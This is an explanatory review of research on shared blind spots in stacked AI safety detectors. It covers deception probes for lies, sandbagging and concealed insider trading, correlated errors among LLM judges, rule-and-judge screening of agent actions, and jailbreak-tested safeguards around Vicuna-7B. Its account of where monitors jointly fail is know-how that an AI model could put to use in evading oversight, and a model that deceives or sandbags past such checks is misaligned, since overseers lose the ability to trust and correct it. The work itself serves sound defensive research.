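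More varied training data has not always helped. Hopkins and colleagues combined several kinds of lie in one training set and found no improvement on unseen kinds. When Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training data for the Apollo probe, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. But in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on general anti-deception data was among the best methods they tried.

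These findings are consistent with each other if new data help only when they include the missing cases or contradict the shortcut. Adding ten new kinds of lie would make a dataset more varied, but if all of them disobeyed the model's instructions, a detector could still use the compliance shortcut. Even very broad datasets are missing some cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which it calls the largest and most diverse falsehood dataset to date, but only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning by the model.

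### Shared gaps and different gaps

Detectors trained on the same dataset can all miss the kinds of lie it lacks, while detectors trained on datasets with different gaps can catch lies that the others miss. Suppose the kinds of lie missing from a dataset make up 10% of lies in use, and each detector misses every lie of a kind missing from its training data but catches the rest. Ten detectors trained on this dataset together still miss 10% of lies. Two detectors trained on datasets that each lack a different 10% together miss none, and if half of each gap overlaps, they miss 5%.

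In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the prompts used to produce a probe's training examples affected its performance more than any other factor tested, and different prompts worked best for different kinds of deception. An operator could run several such probes together to cover more kinds of deception, although each would add false alarms.

Whether two training sets have different gaps can depend on the model. Kumar trained one probe on false answers to factual questions and another on role-play, then tested both on a third set, in which the model contradicts its own beliefs. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the factual probe had an AUROC of 0.22 and the role-play probe 0.85, so the role-play probe could have compensated for the factual probe's failure. On the 27-billion-parameter model, both probes failed, with AUROCs of 0.15 and 0.22.

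The research group EleutherAI found a similar mixture in a lie-detection competition in July 2026. Each of five linear probes it examined did very well on some datasets and inverted on at least one it hadn't been trained on. EleutherAI doesn't say whether they inverted on the same one. Its results for three other probes, baselines supplied by the organisers, are more informative. On Nemotron 3 Super, all three were close to chance on both validation sets. On Gemma 3, the follow-up probe modelled on Did-You-Lie scored 0.34 on one set, where the other two scored 0.75 and 0.81. On the other set, it scored 0.71 and they scored 0.46 and 0.58.

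## How the number of ways cases can differ affects shared blind spots

Detectors can catch each other's misses only if they miss different cases, and how much their misses can differ depends on how varied the cases are. If phishing differed from ordinary mail only by having a link, every phishing detector would have to respond to links. If it differs in hundreds of ways, detectors can respond to different features, but any training set will also lack most of the combinations of features that can occur.

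Behavioural dimensionality is the number of independent ways in which the cases a detector judges can differ. It isn't a standard quantity, and there is no agreed way to measure it for emails or chatbot requests. It also differs from the number of inputs a detector receives and the number of weights it contains. If emails vary only in links and urgency, their behavioural dimensionality is two, even if each email reaches the detector as thousands of numbers and the detector has billions of weights.

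Biologists who study animal movement face a similar problem when they measure the dimensionality of behaviour. About 100 muscles take part in human speech, but Bialek (2020), in *What do we mean by the dimensionality of behavior?*, points out that this doesn't make language 100-dimensional. A fruit fly has about 80 muscles in its thorax, so counting muscles would make its behaviour nearly as high-dimensional as human language. Bialek instead defines dimensionality as the smallest number of facts about an animal's past that give the best possible prediction of its future behaviour. For some kinds of behaviour this number has no upper limit, and the same could be true of the ways people phrase harmful requests.

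### Thin coverage

Suppose we describe each message by 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has a link, mentions money or comes from a known sender. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million, so a training set of 10,000 messages contains at most 1% of them.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Possible combinations | Largest share that 10,000 cases can contain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% |
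| 15 | 32,768 | 31% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.95% |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 0.0009% |

Each extra attribute doubles the number of combinations, so developers would have to double the training set just to keep the same coverage.

Covering every combination of all 20 attributes is a strict standard, because few judgements depend on all 20 at once. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a more flexible measure, t-way coverage, which is the share of all valid combinations of t attributes that appear in the data. If attributes occurred at random, 10,000 messages would contain practically every combination of any ten attributes, but fewer than half of the combinations of 14. Real data cover fewer combinations because attributes tend to occur together. In the six phishing training messages, links and urgent wording always occurred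 together, so only two of the four possible combinations appeared.

The same paper defines a measure for comparing two datasets, which is the share of attribute combinations in one that are absent from the other. For links and urgency, half of the combinations in the four new phishing messages were absent from training. The measure works only for attributes someone has listed. Like the harmless training messages, the friendly note asking for bank details has neither a link nor urgent wording. Unless someone had listed requests for bank details as an attribute, the measure would therefore count the note as covered, even though both detectors missed it.

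### When an unseen combination causes a miss

If a combination is absent from the detectors' shared training data, none of them has trained on it. They may still handle it correctly if they can infer the response from the combinations they did train on.

For example, if each of the 20 attributes adds a fixed amount to a message's suspiciousness, a detector has to learn only 21 numbers, one weight per attribute and a constant. Ten thousand messages are plenty, although they cover less than 1% of the combinations. If the effect of an attribute can depend on one other attribute, there are 211 numbers to learn. With interactions among up to four attributes there are 6,196, which 10,000 suitable messages could still determine. With interactions among up to five there are 21,700, more than 10,000 messages can determine, so many different detectors would fit the same data.

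In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to recognise two attributes, such as shape and colour, on some combinations and tested them on the rest. They proved that if a network represents an image as the sum of one part for its shape and one for its colour, two combinations for each shape and each colour are enough to determine the correct response to all the others. With ten shapes and ten colours, that is 20 of the 100 combinations.

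The networks learned this additive structure only when the training data were highly diverse. With little variety, they relied on spurious features. Adding more values and combinations helped, but adding more images of the same combinations did not. Large pretrained models did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect. Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations, which favoured the networks.

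Models find completely new attribute values harder than new combinations of familiar ones. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 5,000 training runs on six image datasets, using fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, some of them pretrained. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations. Accuracy on new combinations generally rose with the number of attributes that a test image shared with the most similar training image. When the individual values were also new, no model generalised properly on any dataset.

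A stack that mixes these architectures would therefore have little protection against a new kind of value. But the architecture can matter for new combinations. Camposampiero and colleagues designed one that learns to treat attributes separately, and report that it improved accuracy by about 23% over the baselines.

Ordinary held-out tests can even make the worse training set look better. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports that as training data became less diverse, accuracy on familiar combinations rose and accuracy on new ones fell. Fewer combinations are easier to learn, so a developer who compared two training sets by held-out accuracy could choose the narrower one, and every detector trained on it would have the same larger blind spot.

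### Room to differ

A simple linear picture shows how dimensionality affects the overlap between blind spots. Let cases vary in d independent directions, where a direction can be a single attribute or a mixture of several. Each detector computes r different weighted sums and raises an alarm if any of them moves far enough from its usual value. (An ordinary linear probe computes one weighted sum, so for a probe r is 1.)

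A change to a case goes unnoticed if it leaves all r sums the same. Each sum rules out one direction, so a single detector has d − r unseen directions. If k detectors have randomly placed directions, they compute k·r sums between them, and the number of directions unseen by all of them is:

unseen directions = max(0, d − k·r)

If cases can differ in d = 100 directions and each detector responds to r = 40 of them, each detector misses 60. Any two detectors must then share at least 20 unseen directions, and randomly placed detectors share exactly 20. A third randomly placed detector covers those 20. If each detector responds to only 10 directions, it takes ten detectors to cover all 100.

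| Detectors | 40 random directions each | 10 random directions each | 40 random attributes each | The same 40 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 36 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 70 | 22 | 60 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 60 |

If every detector learns the same directions from the same data, 60 directions stay unseen however many detectors the operator adds (last column). In an intermediate case, 30 of each detector's 40 directions are common to all the detectors and the rest are random. Each extra detector then removes only 10 unseen directions, so it takes seven detectors in total to leave none.

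The column for random attributes shows averages for detectors that each respond to 40 of 100 listed attributes. Two such detectors usually respond to some of the same attributes, so on average they leave 36 unseen, instead of the 20 they would leave with no overlap. Random mixtures avoid this problem because two of them almost never coincide. The formula therefore underestimates the shared blind spots of detectors that respond to distinct features such as links or urgent wording.

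### Where the linear picture fails

The number of unseen directions is a poor guide to the miss rate. Suppose a novel case differs from familiar ones by a change of size 1 in a random direction, and a detector raises an alarm only if the part of the change it responds to has a size of at least 0.5. For a detector that responds to 10 of 100 directions, that part typically has a size of about 0.32. Ten such detectors that together cover all 100 directions still catch fewer than 3% of these cases. A single detector that responds to 40 directions catches about 99%, although it leaves 60 unseen.

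The formula describes the worst case, where a new kind of target case lies entirely in the unseen directions, either by chance or because somebody looked for one that does. Random test cases are unlikely to lie there. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, describes how Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. The network's boundary was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one axis per dimension. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, even though most of the axes were too short or too long to separate the two spheres.

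Testing on random points can miss these errors because a typical point in a high-dimensional space lies a little way along every axis and far along none. The effects of axes that are too short and axes that are too long therefore cancel out. Only points close to a badly wrong axis get the wrong label, and random sampling almost never produces one. Two networks of this kind could have the same wrong axes or different ones, and an ordinary test would not show which.

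The directions that real detectors respond to also vary from case to case. For example, a neural network may respond to a link only when the sender is unknown. Where the training data don't determine a response, the network may still respond arbitrarily because of its starting weights. The picture is useful mainly for contrasting its extremes, in which detectors learn either unrelated directions or the same ones.

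### Evidence that networks learn similar things

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source will, with high probability, share directions in which changing the input causes errors. This is a reason to doubt that detectors' blind spots are placed at random.

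In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted independent directions in which a limited change to an image of a handwritten digit made a small network misread it. They found about 44 per image on average, and about 25 of these also misled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the figures were about 15 and 2. The images have 784 pixels, so two random sets of 44 directions would almost certainly have none in common.

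The broadest evidence comes from Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations, which differed in architecture, size (from about 0.3 million to 44 million weights), training method and starting weights. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave them 151,407 models to compare.

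Mao and colleagues described each model by the probabilities it gave to ten labels for each of 50,000 training images. Because the ten probabilities for an image must add up to 1, this amounts to 450,000 free numbers per model. They then measured the distance between every pair of models and looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved those distances.

| Dimensions in the map | Distances preserved, training images | Distances preserved, test images |
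|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 63% |
| 50 | 98% | 95% |

The figures give a measure of fit similar to the share of variance explained. These dimensions describe how the models differ from one another, not how the images differ. They still matter for shared blind spots, because if thousands of training configurations vary in only a few important ways, they can't produce thousands of unrelated blind spots, however many weights the networks have.

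Architecture had the largest effect on how the networks developed during training, followed by the training method. Networks that differed only in their starting weights followed very similar paths. The differences between architectures were larger on test images, but networks of one architecture still made the same kinds of mistakes. This suggests that a second architecture adds more to a stack than a second seed. Some of the difference between architectures is in quality, though. The median test error was 40% for the fully connected networks and 10% for the large residual networks, so the two could respond differently without the weaker one being much use as a backup.

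The result is less damaging to layered defences than the 76% makes it look. Most of the 151,407 models were only partly trained, and every run started with similar, uninformed predictions and moved towards the same labels, so the main dimension of the map largely reflects how far a model's training had progressed. Agreement between finished models on training images is also expected, because nearly all of them fitted the labels. The 63% for test images is more relevant, but those images came from the same source as the training images. Because the distances are averages over all the images, two models could respond in opposite ways to a rare kind of image and still lie close together on the map.

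### Probes matched to kinds of deception

Deception probes offer a more direct test of whether detectors for one target can usefully differ. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares probes on ten deception datasets using AUROC. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Each probe was trained using a pair of prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for that kind of deception.

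| Probe used | Average AUC over ten datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best deception-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

Matching a probe to each dataset improved performance more than three times as much as finding one better probe for all of them. On a dataset where models contradict known facts under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. A probe for concealment did best on sandbagging but scored only 0.657.

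The 0.108 is probably too high, because picking the best of many probes on the test data favours probes that did well by luck. To check this, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 kinds, but was among the top three probes on only eight. Knowing the kind of deception in advance clearly helps, but less reliably than one would expect from the 0.108.

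The 16 probes also amounted to far fewer than 16 different detectors. The researchers grouped them by how closely their scores correlated, and found two groups of six, one of three and one probe on its own. In the tightest group, which included the probes for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. An operator who added all six would get many more chances for false alarms but little extra coverage. Changing the factual statements used in training made even less difference. Across 2,000 probes, it accounted for 2.5% of the variation in performance, compared with 70.6% for the choice of prompts.

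But the model's activations contained more information than any of these probes used. A probe trained on examples from the test dataset itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So a lack of usable directions can't fully explain why the detectors were similar.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the directions that a probe fails to use. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with examples of deceptive role-play, then tested them on other kinds of deception. They calculated the principal components of the activations, which are directions at right angles to each other, ranked by how much the training activations vary along them. They kept the top 100 and searched for a small set of these on which a probe trained only on role-play would also work well on the other kinds of deception.

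| Probe trained on role-play | Hiding insider trading in a report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Best small set found using labelled target examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

A probe trained on an average of 15 components for the insider-trading report, or 14 for sandbagging, did nearly as well as one trained on the target examples. Selecting the components that the original probe weighted most heavily gave no improvement over using the full activations. The role-play data contained directions that would have worked on other kinds of deception, but ordinary training put most of the weight on different directions. Two probes trained in the usual way on these data would presumably both put most of their weight on those same directions.

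The bottom row is an upper bound, because the search used labelled examples of the deception it was meant to detect. The method in the middle row used no such examples. A language model described each component from the role-play examples at its two extremes and rated how likely the component was to apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the highest rating, which closed 78% of the gap for the insider-trading report but only 25% for sandbagging. Only five components appeared in the best sets for more than one test dataset, so a set that works for one kind of deception may not suit another. The experiments cover only one model, linear probes and one source of training data. They also test each probe alone, so they don't measure how many cases several probes would miss together.

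### When more dimensions help a stack

A stack of detectors has more clues to use when target cases can differ from harmless cases in more ways. But if target cases can also differ more widely from one another, along more dimensions, they have more ways to avoid the clues the detectors rely on.

Suppose phishing messages normally contain m equally good clues, each detector relies on one of them, and a new message lacks one clue at random:

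| Clues | One detector misses | Two miss, each with a random clue | Two miss, same clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 10% |

With ten clues, two detectors that choose separately miss a tenth as many messages as two that rely on the same clue. If the operator could ensure that the detectors used different clues, they would miss none. With only one clue, a second detector catches nothing that the first one misses.

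More clues don't help if senders can remove them just as easily. If a new message lacks five of the ten clues, a detector that relies on one random clue misses it half of the time, and two such detectors both miss it a quarter of the time. The rates are the same when there are only two clues and the message lacks one. Each extra attribute that messages can have or lack also doubles the number of combinations that the training set would need to cover.

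Higher dimensionality helps a stack when it adds clues that are hard to remove together and the detectors rely on different ones. The evidence from image classifiers and deception probes suggests that ordinary training often doesn't lead detectors to rely on different clues, even when the data contain enough of them. Higher dimensionality harms a stack when target cases vary in ways that the training data don't and what the detectors learned doesn't generalize to those cases. The answers about "food flavorings" are an extreme example, because a single substitution removed most of the clues.

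## How often language models and safety detectors fail together

Most data on shared failures come from general language models answering multiple-choice questions, because leaderboards publish every model's answers. Only a few studies have recorded which cases safety detectors miss. The results for general models are useful background, but researchers usually check whether two models give the same wrong answer. The joint miss rate of a stack depends instead on whether its detectors miss the same cases.

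### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used three datasets. The first had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and the second had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. In the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. For each pair of models on a leaderboard, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two models had chosen the same wrong answer.

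When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would match 33% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions had nine wrong answers, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. One Helm pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

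Models from the same company matched more often, by 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also matched more often. In the Helm regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones, even if they came from different companies. On HuggingFace the difference was about 5 points.

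Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This may also partly explain the effect of accuracy. Good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are concentrated on questions with a convincing wrong answer, or perhaps an incorrect answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences between wrong answers or between questions.

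The 60% figure doesn't measure how often the second model fails when the first one does, so it is not an error correlation and can't be used in the formula for the joint miss rate. Any pair of detectors would score 100% on this measure, because a detector can miss a case in only one way.

The résumé data more closely resemble a stack of detectors. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. An applicant got no interview only if every firm rejected them, just as a target case gets through a stack only if every detector misses it. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When 20 firms used different language models, about 20% got none, the share expected with between five and six independent firms. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the models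 were right to reject them.

### Allowing for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an earlier measure, error consistency, that removes this expected agreement:

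similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. The two detectors from earlier each miss 10% of harmful requests, and both miss the same 4.6%. Their results match on 89.2% of harmful requests, so their similarity is (0.892 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.4. This equals φ, as it does for any two detectors with equal miss rates. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, uses the same formula but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, so a model that narrowly prefers one answer counts as close to a model that narrowly prefers another.

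They used CAPA to study language models as judges. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high marks. But the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

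Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The result matters most for a detector that checks another model's work for mistakes. It is less relevant to a detector for harmful requests, which can recognise the subject of a request without knowing the answer.

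Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy, matching each model only with models from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture (Mamba) didn't seem to be enough to avoid it. These findings are correlations. Goel and colleagues point out that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

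### Predicting shared failures from writing samples

The models in both studies date mostly from 2024 or earlier. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) covers 38 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6. Tieman and Markou tested whether pairs of models whose text comes from different underlying processes are less likely to fail together. They had no records of how the models were built, so they inferred the differences from the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts.

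Their method uses file compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with patterns in common compress better together than separately. If C is the compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is:

distance = ( C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y) ) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If each text compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together compress to 1,700, the distance is 0.7. Two texts can be close just because they use the same characters with the same frequencies, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the bytes of each text in random order. They kept only the part of the original distance that the distance between the scrambled texts didn't predict.

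They then gave the models ten unrelated benchmarks, five times each, and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely two wrong answers to a question were to match by chance. This baseline is better than assuming that models choose wrong answers at random, because it accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

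Pairs of models with a greater distance between them shared fewer failures. The rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the models' texts were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, though the interval included zero on six. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the closest group of pairs to 0.086 for the most distant.

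An operator might use such a distance to shortlist models before collecting data on failures. But a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank, and even the most distant pairs shared more failures than expected by chance. Nobody has tested whether the distance predicts the joint misses of safety detectors. An operator who has labelled cases can learn more by counting joint misses directly.

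### Nine judges with the same task

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ between judges on a language task rather than a safety task. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

Over 1,000 items, φ between pairs of judges averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when independence predicts less than one. Kohli converts the average φ into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics:

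effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

For k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. A majority vote of the nine was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On another dataset, the vote was right on 77.7% of items and the best judge on 84.2%.

A stack that raises an alarm when any one judge does would do somewhat better than a vote. If every wrong label counted as a miss, the best judge would miss 28% of items, and all nine together would miss 5.1%. That is about 2.6 multiplication-equivalent layers (the number of independent layers that would do as well), but the stack would also produce nine sets of false alarms.

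Difficulty, as measured by disagreement among human annotators, explains little of this overlap. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the annotators disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group, which leaves only the correlation due to differences between the groups. The average φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060. But this measure misses items that are easy for people and can still be hard for every model.

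### Rules and judges for agent actions

AI agents can run commands, change files and send data, so some operators screen each proposed action before it runs. Yang measured joint misses among five such detectors. One is a rule layer of 174 text patterns, and the other four are language-model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. All five screened the same 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

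Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 cases. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 6 of the same cases (1.1%), but they both missed 29 (5.2%). Pairing one of these judges with the rule layer worked much better, even though the rule layer alone missed 13.4% of cases. Both missed only 7 cases (1.3%), close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

These figures treat a referral to a human as a catch. Yang's strict count treats it as a miss, because the action hasn't been stopped unless somebody reviews it. The difference is large for the OpenAI judge, which referred 47 of the 560 cases. Its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. Under the strict count, the two kinds of pair are clearly different:

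| Pair | φ | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (6 pairs) | 0.33 to 0.60 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rule layer and one judge (4 pairs) | −0.03 to 0.05 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

All four judges together were worth 1.65 layers. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, if at all. Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek, and each pair it formed with one of the other four was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

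A detector's own miss rate was a poor guide to how many cases it would catch that other detectors missed. Yang took each possible set of three judges and checked how many of their joint misses another detector would catch. Each set had between 19 and 32 joint misses under the strict count.

| Detector added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Additional cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 17 to 28 |
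| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 17 to 28 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 0 to 13 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 to 3 |

The extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but did not improve the stack's joint coverage, because other detectors already caught every case they caught. A developer who tested only the rule layer would have seen a clear improvement. The new rules also raised φ between the rule layer and the judges on the cloud cases, because the judges missed a larger share of the cases the rule layer still missed.

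### Weaknesses of the rule layer

The rule layer missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (53%) from areas its rules weren't written for, such as cloud identity and software supply chains. It missed about 6% on the other two collections, but its developers had tuned it on one of them and fixed gaps they found with the other. A detector that misses 53% of cases lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if their errors are completely independent.

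Yang didn't establish that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. A φ near zero could mean independence or too little data, and 7 joint misses in 560 cases are compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 2.6%. He therefore ran equivalence tests, which require evidence that any association is small. One test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second detector misses a case when the first misses it, divided by the odds when the first catches it. To pass, a pair's whole 90% interval had to lie between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four pairs passed. For three of them, the interval would have been too wide even if the estimate had been exactly 1.

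All four pairs passed a looser test, which required the absolute value of φ to be below 0.30. But a pair of judges that clearly fail together, with an odds ratio of 8.5, also passed. Yang had included the judge pairs to check the test, and he concluded that passing it proves nothing.

On another research team's collection of risky shell commands, every detector missed most of the 558 cases, with miss rates from 60% to 77%. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rule-and-judge pairs scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections. The judge pairs scored lower, between 0.11 and 0.19. Mixing rules with judges seems to help, but how much depends heavily on whether the rules suit the cases.

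### Seven safeguards around one model

Yang used a fixed list of actions that were not changed to get past the detectors. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptively chosen inputs to test seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open language model from 2023. The safeguards were two filters that examine a prompt's wording, a guard model trained to classify harmful text, two probes, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a method that answers several slightly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. The tests covered 100 harmful behaviours (things a model should refuse to help with). A safeguard failed on a behaviour if the model gave a harmful answer with that safeguard in place.

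Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three easily confused questions: whether two safeguards fail on the same behaviours when each faces inputs chosen for it, whether they fail on the same inputs, and how often the whole stack fails when the inputs are chosen for the stack.

Measuring failures over behaviours can give a completely different answer from measuring them over inputs. Suppose two safeguards fail on exactly the same behaviours, but each stops every input that gets past the other. Over behaviours, φ is 1, which suggests that the second safeguard is useless, even though the pair stops every input.

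Between pairs of the six safeguards other than the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This correlation was no higher than one would get by testing the unprotected model twice, so it doesn't show that the safeguards share large blind spots. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the test three times with no safeguard present, and the results of those runs correlated with each other at an average of 0.62, with individual estimates from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026.

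The guard model had a φ of at most 0.11 with any other safeguard, mainly because it failed on only 3% of behaviours and so had few failures to share. Its failure rate depended on the test, rising to 19% on a second set of adaptively chosen inputs, even though the other six safeguards all did better on that set than on the first.

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the correlation comes from some behaviours being easier to obtain than others. They used two methods:

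- They controlled for how often the unprotected model gave a harmful answer for each behaviour. The average φ among the six safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%.
- They fitted a statistical model in which each behaviour has a single difficulty and the safeguards otherwise fail independently, much as in the Eckhardt and Lee model. It predicted an average φ of 0.487, which is 83% of the observed value.

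The first method put the share due to difficulty at only 34% on a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests much more readily. The share evidently varies between models, so operators cannot assume it will be the same in their own stacks.

When all the safeguards faced the same 800 inputs, the φ between one of the filters and one of the probes was exactly 1. Neither had blocked any inputs, so both sets of results were those of the unprotected model. Without the unprotected model for comparison, their agreement would have wrongly suggested a shared blind spot. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800 inputs.

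Multiplying failure rates is also badly misleading when safeguards are inactive. The unprotected model gave a harmful answer for 74% of behaviours, so six safeguards that did nothing would each have a failure rate of 74%. Multiplying these rates counts the model's own refusals six times and gives 16%, as though the safeguards together stopped most of the harmful answers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the measured failure rate of each assembled stack with a composed estimate, the share of behaviours on which every safeguard had failed when tested separately.

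| Stack | Best safeguard alone | Composed estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| The two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Six, without the guard model, on Llama-2 | 5% | 1% | 6% |

With all seven safeguards, there were too few failures for a useful comparison. Without the guard model, the composed estimate for the remaining six was too optimistic by 10 percentage points, and combining them achieved less than half of the predicted improvement over the best single safeguard. None of the four assembled pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

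Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but random variation between runs could account for much of it. If the unprotected model fails on 74% of behaviours in each of two runs, and the runs correlate at 0.62, it fails on about 67% in both. A composed estimate from those two runs would be about 7 points too low, even with no safeguards in place. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points.

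The refusals of harmless prompts are better evidence that the safeguards interact, because those prompts were fixed in advance. The assembled stack's extra refusals came from 23 prompts that no safeguard refused on its own.

### Why the cause of the overlap is still unknown

Yang's φ for two judges is often similar in size to Alotaibi and Ahmed's φ for two safeguards, but they measure different things. Yang calculated φ over actions, using the same actions for every detector. His values can therefore go into the formula for the joint miss rate, as long as future actions resemble his collections and nobody adapts them to the detectors. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated their main values over behaviours, with different inputs for each safeguard. Those values show whether the same kinds of harm are hard to prevent for both safeguards, but not how often one input gets past both.

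The two studies, and Kohli's, also attribute very different shares of the overlap to difficulty, partly because each measured difficulty in its own way:

| Study | How it measured difficulty | Share attributed to difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Disagreement among human annotators | 7% to 14% of the accuracy lost in voting |
| Yang | How many other detectors missed the case | 32% to 62% of the joint misses beyond independence |
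| Alotaibi and Ahmed | How often the unprotected model gave a harmful answer | 71% of the correlation, or 34% on Llama-2 |

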